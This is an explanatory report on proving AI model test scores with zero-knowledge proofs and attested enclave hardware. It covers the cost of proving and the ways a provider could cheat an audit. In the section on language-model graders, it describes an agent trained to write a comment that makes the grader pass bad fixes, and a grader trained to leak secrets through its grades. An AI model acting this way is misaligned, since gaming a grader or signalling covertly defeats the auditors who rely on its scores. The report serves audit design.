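Softmax, which turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, needs exponentials. Looking them up in a table with an entry for every possible score would require an enormous table. Liang and colleagues shift the scores so that none is positive, then split each one into digits. In decimal, for example, the exponential of −347 is the product of the exponentials of −300, −40 and −7, so three tables of ten entries can replace one table of a thousand. The provider looks up each digit and proves the multiplication by sumcheck. Normalisation, which keeps activations at a similar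 size from layer to layer, requires a sum of squares, which sumcheck can prove. It also requires one lookup of an inverse square root for each row.

### Joining the layers and counting the score

The proof must also link the layers, because otherwise a provider could prove each one correctly on different numbers. It works backwards from the model's output. The sumcheck for the last layer leaves the verifier with one claim about the layer's weights and one about its input. The provider proves the first using its commitment to the weights. The layer's input is the output of the layer before it, so the next sumcheck starts from the second claim, and the verifier checks that the two match exactly. This repeats until the proof reaches the start of the model, where the remaining claims are about the tasks, and the verifier can check them against its own copy of the tasks.

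The circuit calculates the score at the end. On a multiple-choice test, the model gives each option a number and chooses the option with the highest number. South and colleagues show how a circuit can prove which number is highest. Suppose the numbers are 3, 7 and 5, and the provider says the maximum is 7. The circuit subtracts 6, one less than the claimed maximum, from each number to get −3, 1 and −1, then applies ReLU to get 0, 1 and 0. Every result is 0 or 1, so no number exceeds 7, and at least one result is 1, so 7 is among the numbers. The check would fail for a claimed maximum of 5, which would produce a 3, or 9, which would produce only zeros.

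The circuit then compares the chosen option with the right answer, adds up the matches and outputs the total. If the provider wants to prove only a score of at least 90 out of 100, the circuit can check that the total minus 90 isn't negative and keep the total secret.

### The zkLLMPoT protocol step by step

Liang and colleagues combine these parts in zkLLMPoT, a protocol for language models that they published in October 2026. It has eight steps:

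1. The auditor chooses the objective and the range of scores it will accept. The provider turns the architecture and the objective into a circuit that both sides know.
2. The provider commits to the weights, so that it can't fit them to the tasks.
3. The auditor chooses the tasks and sends them to the provider.
4. The provider runs the model, computes the score, and commits to the score and to the activations of every layer.
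5. Working back from the last layer, the provider reduces each claim about a layer's output to a claim about its input and a claim about its weights.
6. The auditor repeats the checks for each reduction and confirms that the claims join up from layer to layer.
7. The auditor checks the provider's openings of the commitments at the random points, checks the remaining claims about the tasks on its own copy, and rebuilds every lookup table itself.
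8. The auditor accepts if every check passes and the score lies in the agreed range.

Rebuilding the tables in step 7 stops the provider from using a table for a different function, which would effectively change the model. Checking the tasks using the auditor's own copy stops the provider from substituting easier ones.

The soundness theorem limits the probability that the auditor accepts a wrong score for the committed weights and chosen tasks. The limit is the sum of three terms: the errors of all the sumchecks and lookups, the error in opening the commitments, and the chance of solving a discrete logarithm. For OPT-1.3B, Meta's open model with 1.3 billion weights, a test on 512 tokens takes 1,926 sumcheck and lookup arguments. Each fails with probability below 2⁻²²⁰, and the probability that any of them fails is below 2⁻²⁰⁹. Liang and colleagues assume 2⁻¹²⁸ for each of the other two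 terms, so the total is about 2⁻¹²⁷, or "127 bits" of security.

The 127-bit figure therefore comes almost entirely from standard assumptions about elliptic curves. A large quantum computer would break those assumptions, which would let a provider open an old commitment to different weights. The commitments would still hide the weights, because their random numbers conceal them from any computer, however powerful. Sable relies instead on hash functions, which are much less vulnerable to quantum computers. Its nominal security is lower, at about 103 bits. Its proofs also aren't zero-knowledge, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

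The theorem covers the protocol's design. In their experiments, Liang and colleagues ran the individual operations on synthetic numbers with the dimensions of real models and added up the results. They did not certify the score of an actual model. They plan to release their code after peer review, and outsiders will then need to search it for mistakes like those Trail of Bits found in Google's checking program.

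### Choosing what to score

The auditor can change the objective without changing the rest of the circuit. Liang and colleagues describe these options:

| Objective | Number the provider proves |
|---|---|
| Language modelling | The model's loss on texts the auditor chose |
| Labelled tasks | The loss on the correct answers only |
| Fairness | The difference in loss between two groups of examples |
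| Memorisation | The loss on one text, where a very low value suggests that the model trained on it |
| Safety | The loss on a set of refusals, or a public score computed from the model's outputs |

The provider can also commit to an earlier version of the model and prove that the new one improves on it.

Loss measures how low a probability the model gave to the correct text. For one token, it is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which extra training on biomedical papers reduced a model's loss on such papers from 1.32 to 0.99, so the probability it gave to a typical correct token rose from about 27% to 37%. They also cite an increase in loss from 1.19 to 1.63 on the kind of text the model had originally learned from, which means that probability fell from about 30% to 20%. A provider could truthfully prove the improvement and leave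 out the decline, so the auditor has to choose texts that cover everything the customer will use the model for.

Loss is also a poor substitute for the success rate in a capability claim. For the bug-fixing agent, it would measure the probability the model assigns to the maintainers' exact fix. A model could write a different fix that works equally well and still have a high loss. It could also have a low loss but get one crucial line wrong. Loss is easier to prove because it takes a single pass over a known text, whereas a success rate requires the model to write its own answer.

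zkLLMPoT proves only how the finished weights perform, not how the model was trained, even though its name is short for a proof of training. Liang and colleagues warn that a certificate is evidence about one property, not a guarantee of a model's safety, origin or fitness for a purpose.

### Good tasks and correct answers

The proof takes the tasks and reference answers as given. If five of 100 reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will get a proved score of 95, while one that has learned the same five mistakes can get 100. South and colleagues accept that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

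Outsiders can look for such faults if the tasks are public. South and colleagues also consider private benchmarks, where the provider or a regulator publishes only a hash of the dataset. A score on a private benchmark means nothing on its own, but two models can be compared if their proofs refer to the same hash.

In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) treat proofs as evidence that a human auditor has to interpret. This seems right, because a proof can remove the auditor's need to trust the provider's arithmetic, but somebody still has to judge whether the test was good.

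### The integer version and the served model

The proof covers the whole-number version of the model, while customers usually get the floating-point version. Solberg had both versions predict each next token of a standard text, and their predictions differed at 13.7% of positions. For FlashProve, Anthropic found differences at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text.

A single different token can change everything the model writes afterwards. If each token had an independent 86.3% chance of matching, the two versions would write the same 50 tokens less than once in a thousand attempts. Their test scores can still be close. On two Qwen3 models, Solberg's whole-number versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A proved score is therefore a reasonable guide to the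 served model's average on such tests, although this closeness has been measured, not proved. Neither test measures how much the differences matter when an agent takes many steps in a row.

A provider can avoid the problem by serving the whole-number version to customers, as Solberg intends. Otherwise, the auditor should run both versions on the same tasks and report the difference. The auditor should also make the provider fix the scale and the rounding before the provider sees the tasks. South and colleagues advise providers to adjust these settings on the test set until the accuracy looks right, and only then to make the proofs, which take a lot of computation. This is sensible engineering, but in an audit it lets the provider try several versions of the model and prove the score of whichever happened to do best.

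In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes proving the floating-point computation itself. The provider serves the model as usual, records its intermediate results, and later proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct to within the expected rounding error. This guarantee is weaker, because with the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every response and still pass. Stricter settings require more proofs. Even if the provider doesn't cheat, the served model may not have a single output to compare with. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how commercial models can give different answers to the same question even when they always pick the most probable token.

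### Answers that don't fit in a circuit

Multiple-choice tests suit zero-knowledge proofs because the model answers with one token and grading takes one comparison. An agent that fixes bugs writes hundreds or thousands of tokens, each depending on those before it. The provider can run the model first and then prove all the tokens in parallel, but the proofs must also show that the model generated each token from the text that actually came before it.

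Most models choose each token partly at random, so the proof has to cover the random numbers too. If the provider could pick them, it could run the model 20 times on each task and prove only the best answer, and the score would no longer show the model's average success rate. In Sable, the random numbers come from a seed that the provider doesn't control, and the proof also covers where the model stopped writing. According to Solberg, FlashProve checks neither, so a provider could cut a response short and still have a valid proof for the shorter text. An auditor can avoid the randomness by requiring the model always to choose its most probable token, but customers may use it with different settings.

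Grading is also difficult. South and colleagues had a very small language model write answers for HumanEval, a set of programming exercises graded by running the code. The simple solution is to publish the code with a proof that the committed model wrote it, so that anyone can run the tests. To keep the code secret, the provider would also have to prove that it ran correctly and passed, which South and colleagues consider much harder. For the bug-fixing agent, the circuit would have to contain the project's software and its whole test suite.

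Publishing the answers is therefore usually better when the grading is complicated. The provider gives up some privacy but keeps its weights secret, and outsiders can inspect the grading as well as the score. Publishing is also the only practical choice when people do the grading, as referees did for First Proof. The provider could use a circuit to prove the average of their signed marks, but the verifier would still have to trust the referees' judgement.

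## What zero-knowledge proofs cost for large models and tool-using agents

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models. By November, a single graphics processor (GPU) could prove about 110 tokens a second for a model with 400 billion weights, which is fast enough for short answers. An agent's work is harder to prove because its transcript (everything it reads and writes during a task) can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and much of that text comes from tools instead of the model.

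### The fastest published systems

The 110 tokens a second come from FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta that uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token. Proving work grows with those active weights rather than the model's full 400 billion. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

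FlashProve reaches full speed only when it handles many requests together. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports 111 tokens a second for a batch of 24 requests but 17 for a single request. A request can have at most 1,024 tokens, and proving one of that length alone would take about a minute. The provider must also commit to the weights, which takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that proving takes about 72 times the GPU time of running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load in the comparison.

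*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) generated proofs for complete responses from two smaller models, GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 3. Spreading the work over several machines raised the proving speed to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute. The zkLLMPoT times in the table below are sums of separately timed operations.

The startup Attestable announced figures for a larger Google model, Gemma 4 31B, in August 2026. Three mathematicians founded the company in 2025 to help AI laboratories prove to outsiders that they run their systems securely, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. Its launch post said that practical zero-knowledge proofs had been "considered impossible", and added, "We solved it." noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an analysis of the launch, quotes the company's more modest technical post as calling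 the figures "alpha results" and limiting the text to 16K tokens, a sixteenth of what the model can handle.

| System | Model | Conditions | Proving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | Complete responses | 174 tokens a minute | 1–3.7 seconds |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | Complete responses | 86 tokens a minute | 1–3.7 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | Four models with 1.1–1.5 billion weights | 512 tokens, one A100 GPU | 41–59 seconds in all | Under 0.5 seconds, 17–20 MiB per proof |
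| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion weights | 512 tokens, one A100 | 131 seconds in all | Under 0.5 seconds |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | One 16K-token text, one H100 GPU, 8-bit matrix products | 53 tokens a second | 0.16–0.65 seconds, 4.4–7.9 MiB per proof |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens, one H100, 4-bit weights | 111 tokens a second | 17 seconds, 18.8 MB per proof |

### Why the speeds can't be ranked

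The table's speeds for FlashProve and Attestable's system are not directly comparable. FlashProve's is twice as high, but it was measured on 24 short texts and Attestable's on one long text. Attestable's speed rose to 77 tokens a second with a batch of four 4K-token texts, and FlashProve's fell to 17 with a single request. The tests also used different models and different arithmetic precision. zkLLMPoT's times are for scoring existing text and assume a GPU with no other users. Liang and colleagues saw the same work take up to 70 times as long when other users shared the machine.

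Speedups over earlier systems are also hard to compare. On GPT-2, DeepProve takes 0.34 seconds per token, and zkAgent, a system for agents (Wang, Lou and colleagues, *zkAgent*, 2026), takes 0.40 seconds. Yet DeepProve's advertised speedup is 20 to 60 times and zkAgent's is 767 times, so the two teams can't have used the same baseline. Even a ratio within one paper can be wrong. noze examined a paper that put the overhead of proving at about 1,000 times the original computation, and found that the paper's own two timings gave a ratio of 75.

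A fast proof is also useless if someone can forge it. As of 12 August, Attestable had not named its proof system or published an analysis of its soundness, so outsiders could not examine its claim of 100 bits of security. Anthropic published FlashProve's code and wrote its main security guarantees as computer-checked proofs. But the company doesn't promise that the paper, the computer-checked protocol and the running code match, so someone still has to compare them by hand. Trail of Bits exploited this kind of mismatch when it forged a proof for Google's checking program.

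### The cost of proving 500 agent tasks

If an auditor tests the bug-fixing agent on 500 bugs and each transcript has 50,000 tokens, the provider has to prove 25 million tokens. That would take 202 days at DeepProve's speed for Gemma 3, 9.4 days at its best distributed speed, and 5.5 days at Attestable's speed. Because the transcripts are separate, a provider with 500 H100s could prove one on each. At Attestable's speed, this would shorten the wait to 16 minutes without reducing the total amount of computing.

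These estimates are too low because they assume that proving time per token doesn't increase with transcript length. A language model compares each token with all the tokens before it, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. In zkLLMPoT, the softmax step for these comparisons took 56–64% of the proving time at only 512 tokens. A 50,000-token transcript is about 98 times as long but contains about 9,500 times as many pairs of tokens. If softmax proving time grew in proportion to the number of pairs, softmax alone would take at least two and a half days per transcript for a model with 1.3 billion weights. All 500 transcripts would take one A100 more than three years.

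Length limits are a more immediate obstacle. Attestable can cover about a third of such a transcript, and FlashProve about a fiftieth. Proving the transcript in separate pieces doesn't solve this, because the agent's last step may depend on a file it read at the start. A proof of the last piece would also have to cover the earlier text.

FlashProve could handle 25 million tokens of short answers, such as those to exam questions, in about 2.6 days. The auditor would then receive about 24,400 proofs totaling 458 GB. Checking them one at a time, with 24 processor threads working on each proof, would take 4.8 days, longer than making them. But a single thread can check a proof in 21 seconds, so giving each thread its own proof would cut the total to about six hours.

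A frontier model would raise the cost, but outsiders usually can't calculate by how much because the company keeps the number of active weights secret. FlashProve's overhead allows a rough estimate. The restated Python claim allows $5 of computing per bug, or $2,500 for 500 bugs. If all of that paid for GPU time, and proving cost 72 to 94 times as much, the proofs would cost $180,000 to $235,000. The true figure for an agent could be far higher because FlashProve's ratio comes from short texts.

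In zkLLMPoT, the verifier must also know the model's architecture, which companies with frontier models often keep secret along with the weights. Only someone with the weights can make the proof, so an auditor needs the provider's help. Many providers will therefore prefer hardware attestation, which is much cheaper but requires trust in the chip's maker.

### Proving a random sample

An auditor can reduce the cost by demanding proofs for only some of the transcripts. The provider first runs all 500 tasks and commits to every transcript and its result. The auditor then picks 60 transcripts at random, and the provider has to prove that the committed model wrote them. Suppose 5% of the 500 are false, because the provider edited them or used a stronger model. The chance that 60 random checks miss every false transcript is

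0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%.

If the auditor never picks the same transcript twice, the chance falls to 3.8%. At Attestable's speed, proving 60 transcripts would take about 16 hours instead of 5.5 days, if the system could handle their length.

The sample is much less likely to expose a provider who cheats rarely. If only 1% of the transcripts are false, 60 checks miss them all about 55% of the time, and the auditor would need 299 checks to bring that below 5%. The auditor should therefore allow for some undetected cheating when reading the score. After 60 successful checks, nearly 5% of the transcripts could still be false, so a score of 90% supports a rate of only about 85% on those tasks, before subtracting a margin for chance.

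A provider has no reason to fake a failure, so the auditor can sample only the transcripts that count as successes. If the agent appears to have fixed 450 of the 500 bugs, 25 false transcripts make up 5.6% of the successes, and the chance that 60 checks miss them all falls from 4.6% to 3.2%.

As with the tasks, the auditor or a public lottery must choose the sample after the provider has made its commitments. If the provider could calculate the sample from its own commitments, it could keep changing them until the sample contained no false transcript. With a 4.6% chance of success per attempt, that would take only about 22 attempts on average.

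The auditor also has to reject the whole claim if even one proof is missing or invalid. A provider who faked 25 of the 500 transcripts could expect about three of them to be sampled. If the auditor only counted those three as failed tasks, the provider would still benefit from the other 22.

### Web pages, files and tool results

A proof about a model shows that the model produced a given output from a given input. An agent's input includes files, web pages and command results, which often pass through the provider's servers. The provider can change them before they reach the model.

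In the bug-fixing test, for example, an engineer at the company could write the fix and hide it in a comment in the project's source code. The agent would find the fix and copy it. The change would pass the maintainers' tests, and the proof would be valid because the committed model did write that change after reading that file, but the score would partly measure the engineer's ability.

Wang and colleagues designed zkAgent to close this gap by attaching a proof to each tool result. For data from a website, it uses zkTLS, which proves that the data came from a particular site over an encrypted connection. For a program that runs on the provider's servers, it uses a zkVM, the same kind of proof system as SP1, which Google used for its secret circuits. zkAgent then combines the tool proofs with the proof of the model's work into a single proof of the whole run.

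Proving the entire transcript at once saves time. A language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so running it once over the finished transcript reproduces every prediction. A 512-token transcript from GPT-2 takes about three and a half minutes to prove and 0.42 seconds to check. Wang and colleagues also proved a real run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds, which shows that a proof can cover tools as well as the model. But at GPT-2's proving speed, 25 million tokens would take 116 days, and GPT-2 is far too weak to fix real bugs.

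The tool proofs also have limits. zkTLS proves where a web page came from, but a provider who controls a website could publish the answer there and let the agent fetch it. The Python claim avoids this by giving the agent no internet access. A zkVM proof shows that a program processed its input correctly, but the input could be the doctored source file, so the auditor would have to compare a hash of the project's code with a hash obtained from the project itself. The procedure also has to fix the agent's random choices in advance, as it does for a model without tools.

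For many tests, the auditor could more simply host the project's files and run the agent's commands on its own machines, while the provider ran only the model and scaffold. The auditor would then know that the tool results were genuine, and the weights would stay private. The provider would still have to prove which model wrote the text, but nobody would have to prove in zero knowledge that the project's whole test suite ran correctly. This wouldn't suit a provider whose tools are secret.

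### A marketplace for "proven" agents

Horizen Labs' *Agentic Services Marketplace* lets buyers search for agents and tools that come with zero-knowledge proofs. The company promises that "all service quality claims are cryptographically proven" and stores the results on a blockchain test network. All five listings are marked "In Development". For each one, the company lists what the proof doesn't cover.

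| Listing | What the proof covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CodeAuditor (planned), which looks for security flaws in code | An AI judge gave the audit report scores above a set threshold | Whether the code is free of flaws, and whether the judge is reliable |
| Signals, which predicts the price of the cryptocurrency ether an hour ahead | The committed model made the prediction | Whether the prediction is accurate and its input data correct |
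| WeatherData, which forecasts New York's high temperature | The committed model made the forecast | Whether the forecast is accurate and its input data correct |
| Pulse, which monitors whether other agents are online | The agent answered signed challenges, and the uptime figure follows from the records | Whether the agent does its job, and whether Pulse sent every challenge |
| zkVerify Docs, which searches technical documentation | The passage is in the committed documentation | Whether it is the most relevant passage |

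None of these proofs shows competence. Four of them show only that a program ran on some data or that a record is intact. CodeAuditor's would come closest to showing competence because it would include a judgement of quality, but that judgement would come from another AI model whose error rate a buyer doesn't know. The judgement would become useful evidence if someone tested that model on audits of code with known flaws.

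The models are also tiny, which is why they are easy to prove. Signals multiplies seven market measurements by a table of weights to choose between "bullish", "neutral" and "bearish", and has 24 adjustable numbers in total. WeatherData's model has about 3,100. A proof for models this small doesn't show that the marketplace could offer one for a general-purpose agent.

A track record would give buyers of the two forecasting tools better evidence than a proof. The actual weather and price are soon known, so the seller could publish a dated commitment to each forecast and open them all later. The buyer could then calculate how often the tool was right without knowing anything about the model. Horizen Labs gives the "ZK Verified" badge to any agent with at least one accepted proof, so an agent with inaccurate forecasts can earn it as long as it ran the model it had committed to.

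## Running the test on attested hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, takes much less computation to produce evidence than a zero-knowledge proof, because a chip signs a statement of which program ran. It also keeps the auditor's tasks private, whereas normally the provider can read them once its servers receive them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, a 2025 position paper, argues that existing ways of testing closed models protect auditors' secrets especially poorly.

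### The test, step by step

An attested test of the bug-fixing agent would have seven steps:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on the test program, which gives the agent each bug, runs the maintainers' tests and counts the successes. They also agree on what the program may output and who receives it.
2. One of them rents a machine with a TEE and starts it. Each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control. These hashes, called measurements, form a fingerprint of the software the machine has loaded.
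3. The enclave creates a key pair and keeps the private key to itself. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements and the public key.
4. Each party checks the report. It traces the signature to the chip maker's certificate, looks for a random number it has just sent (which rules out an old report), and compares the measurements with those it expects.
5. The provider uses the public key to send the weights and scaffold in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the tasks in the same way. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
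6. The enclave hashes what it received, runs the agent on the tasks and computes the score.
7. The chip signs a final report that ties the score to the hashes of the agent, the test program and the tasks. The enclave publishes the report and shuts down.

Most of this sequence comes from *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). The details of steps 2 to 4 come from *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026).

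To interpret a measurement, the parties need to know which software produces it. If the software is open source and always builds to an identical file, the auditor can rebuild it and calculate the expected measurement. Otherwise, a matching measurement shows only that the machine loaded the same unknown program as before.

The measurements from step 2 don't cover the weights and tasks, which arrive later, so the test program has to hash those itself. The final signature has to cover both these hashes and the score. Schnabl and colleagues describe the signature that way, but their pseudocode passes only the hashes of the model and the test to the signing function. If a programmer followed the pseudocode literally, someone could attach a genuine report to a different score.

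| Party | What it sees | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Its own weights and scaffold, the measurements and, if agreed, the score | The tasks and the agent's answers |
| Auditor | Its own tasks, the measurements, the score and, if agreed, the answers | The weights and any hidden code |
| Cloud operator | Encrypted memory and network traffic, with its timing and volume | The contents |
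| Relying party | The hashes, the score and the signed report | The weights, the tasks and usually the answers |

A relying party can check the report long after the enclave has shut down. That party should confirm that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the firmware version had no known security holes, and that the measurements match the published software. The agent's hash must match the one in the capability claim, and the test's hash must match one that a trusted auditor has vouched for.

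Since the provider never sees the tasks, the auditor can reuse them. A score out of 500 has 501 possible values, so each score gives the provider at most about nine bits of information, far too little to reveal the tasks. The auditor still has to publish every result so that the provider can't advertise only its best one.

### The Attestable Audits prototype

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge assume that the provider and the auditor distrust each other, and run the test on a third party's machine. In their threat model, an attacker can intercept or alter network traffic, copy the machine's memory, return it to an earlier state, or look for information leaked through side channels such as timing. The model excludes attacks that only shut the service down. Everyone has to trust the hardware vendor, which for the prototype was Amazon's cloud company, AWS.

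The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which couldn't use a GPU. The team therefore chose Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, and compressed each weight to four bits to save memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions), XSum (news summaries) and ToxicChat (user messages that may provoke toxic replies).

| | Enclave, four processor cores | Four cores without an enclave | GPU, 16-bit weights |
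|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%, but it doubled the hourly price because it needed a larger machine. Most of the total slowdown came from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. At their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

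The lower MMLU score matters more to a relying party. With 500 questions, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 7.5 points. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the compressed weights and a shorter limit on the text the model could read. Leaving out answers that the test program couldn't interpret raises the enclave's score to 57.4%. In an optional first stage, the enclave compresses the model and signs the hashes of both versions. Outsiders then know that the compressed version came from the original, but not that it performs as well, so they should apply the score only to the version tested.

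Schnabl and colleagues also note that large models may not fit in the enclave's memory, that the software tools are poor, and that a user might still extract the model by querying it enough times. Running the audit on several vendors' hardware would let each party choose which signature to trust, but it would also put the secrets in more enclaves, and breaking any one of them could leak the secrets.

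### From one processor to eight GPUs

Newer GPUs remove the most serious of these limits. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the processor and the GPU each supply a signed report, and that encryption protects the link between them and the links between GPUs. The auditor checks both reports before sending anything.

The Brussels think tank Pour Demain has run GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs in this mode. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that the protection added 6.7% to GLM-5.1's running time in ordinary use, and 11.1% in another set of runs. They wrote for Tinfoil, which built the enclave platform and has an interest in low figures, but they also reported that the overhead rose to between 33% and 38% when the auditor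 copied out the model's internal activations.

The GPU computes at nearly full speed in either case. The delay comes from encrypting the data that passes between the GPU and the processor. Normally the software records the hundreds of operations needed for one token and replays them with a single instruction. The tool that copies activations can't work with a recording, so the processor has to send each operation separately. A capability test needs only the agent's output, not its activations, so the lower figures apply.

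### A closed Gemini model and hidden questions

In August 2026, Google DeepMind let Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an independent institute for auditing AI, test a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave with one NVIDIA H100 GPU. The processor used Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. AVERI used safety prompts that no model had ever processed, from a reserve held by the benchmark organisation MLCommons. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial in which the model and the questions were both public, so neither side put a real secret at risk.

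The provider's code was harder to handle than its weights, because an auditor needs to know that the code can't send the tasks out of the enclave, but the provider may not want to show it. OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, lets the provider black out parts of its code. A program in the enclave then confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can reach the network.

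Google's model depended on proprietary functions that the team couldn't replace in time, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system exactly, because each build included private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) overstate the protection when they write, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users unless the cloud operator and the chip maker work together against them. Here Google was both the cloud operator and the provider, and it controlled part of the verification. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, but AVERI had to trust it not to. Running the test on another company's cloud, with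 an independent service to verify the report, would have protected AVERI much better.

Nobody published a score from this test. AVERI graded the answers itself and reported to Google in confidence, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The pilot shows that a company will put a closed model through such a test, but the public can't check how well the model did.

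*Attestable Audit* (2026), which is later than the similarly named Cambridge paper, describes another way to handle secret code. One enclave builds the program from its source code and signs a report linking the program to that source. Another runs an agreed auditing program on the source and signs the verdict, for example that the code never opens a network connection. The relying party sees the verdict without seeing the code, but has to trust the auditing program to catch every violation.

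### Audits with more than two parties

Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. That work grows with the number of parties. An audit of the bug-fixing agent might involve one company that owns the model, another that wrote the scaffold, a customer with private bugs, and an auditor. In most existing designs, engineers must work out each time who sends data to which enclave and who checks which report.

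*Cove*, a framework presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, replaces these custom designs with reusable attested computations that the parties join into a workflow. For the bug-fixing agent, one stage could combine the model with the scaffold, a second could run the resulting agent on the customer's bugs, and a third could grade the fixes. The relying party would check that each stage's input had the same hash as the previous stage's output.

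Cove's designers describe three uses: confidential benchmarks, answers that come with evidence of the model's tested capability, and capability checks between two parties. Their open-source implementation demonstrates the benchmark workflow on Intel TDX. It runs on dstack, a platform that can move programs between different types of TEE, according to *Dstack* (2025). This would make it easier for parties who distrust one chip maker to use another.

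A signed chain of stages still doesn't control what happens within each stage. If the scaffold and the customer's code share an enclave, the scaffold could copy the code into its output. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) points out that an existing platform, Cocos AI, lists the programs and datasets in an enclave but doesn't restrict how data moves between them. The 2cVM design adds those restrictions and lets outsiders verify them.

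### A language model as the grader

The maintainers' tests sometimes pass a bad fix, but a human grader would have to read the customer's private code. The parties can instead put a second language model in the enclave to read and grade each fix, so that the grades leave the enclave but the code doesn't.

Both sides then have to agree on more than the grader's name:

- The exact weights, prompt and settings, which they sign before the test.
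- What the grader may read, and what may leave the enclave. If ordinary code limits the output to a single pass or fail, each run reveals at most one bit, even if the grader misbehaves.
- How accurate the grader has to be, measured on fixes that people have already graded.
- How either side can contest a grade.

If the grader's weights are public, both sides can examine it, but the provider can also practise on an identical copy. The provider might find that a certain code comment makes the grader pass a bad fix, and train the agent to write that comment. The auditor could make this harder by drawing the grading prompt at random from an agreed set after the provider has finalised the agent.

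A closed grader is harder to practise on, but at least one side has to rely on a model it can't inspect. Its developer could also have trained it to leak secrets through its grades, for instance by failing a good fix whenever the customer's code contains a particular feature. With five graders from different companies and a majority vote, at least three would have to cooperate to send such a signal.

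The grader will also make ordinary mistakes. If it rejects a good fix, the provider could submit more evidence, such as a test that the fix passes, and the enclave could grade the fix again under rules agreed in advance. The enclave should record every appeal, including those that fail. Otherwise a provider could keep rewording its evidence, unnoticed, until the grader accepted the fix.

### Attested hardware or a zero-knowledge proof?

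The two methods have very different costs and require trust in different people.

| | Attested hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | About 7–11% in Tinfoil's figures for ordinary GPU use | 72–94 times the original GPU time for FlashProve |
| Large model tested | 744 billion weights | 400 billion weights, of which 17 billion are active for each token |
| Length of text | As much as the model and the machine can handle | 1,024 tokens for FlashProve, 16K for Attestable |
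| Arithmetic | Can be the same as in the product | Usually a whole-number version |
| Whom or what to trust | The chip makers, whoever can touch the machine, and the software inside | The mathematical assumptions and the checking software |

An overhead of 7% would add $175 to the $2,500 computing budget for the 500 bug fixes. Zero-knowledge proofs would add at least $180,000, if they could cover the transcripts.

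Enclaves also handle tools more easily. The auditor can load the project's files and test software in encrypted form, which prevents an engineer at the provider from slipping a fix into the source code. This protection covers only what is inside the enclave. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs in an enclave but sends its prompts to Anthropic's Claude over the internet. Anthropic can read those prompts, and the enclave's report doesn't cover the model that answers them.

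A similar gap exists if the measurements leave out a setting that affects the agent's behavior, because the provider can then change that setting without changing the fingerprint. Gloria Z considers incomplete measurements perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail, and cites a Trail of Bits audit that found such weaknesses in WhatsApp's private AI system. An auditor therefore has to check what the fingerprint covers as well as whether it matches.

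### The chip maker, the cloud operator and physical access

Attestation depends on the chip makers' keys. Anyone who obtained a chip's signing key, or could get a false key certified, could sign a report for a test that never took place. Outsiders also can't inspect much of the chips' design and manufacture, which Gloria Z regards as the biggest problem with TEEs. Most buyers of a bug-fixing agent can probably trust Intel or NVIDIA not to forge its test score, but governments that rely on a rival country's chips to verify a treaty have much more reason to worry.

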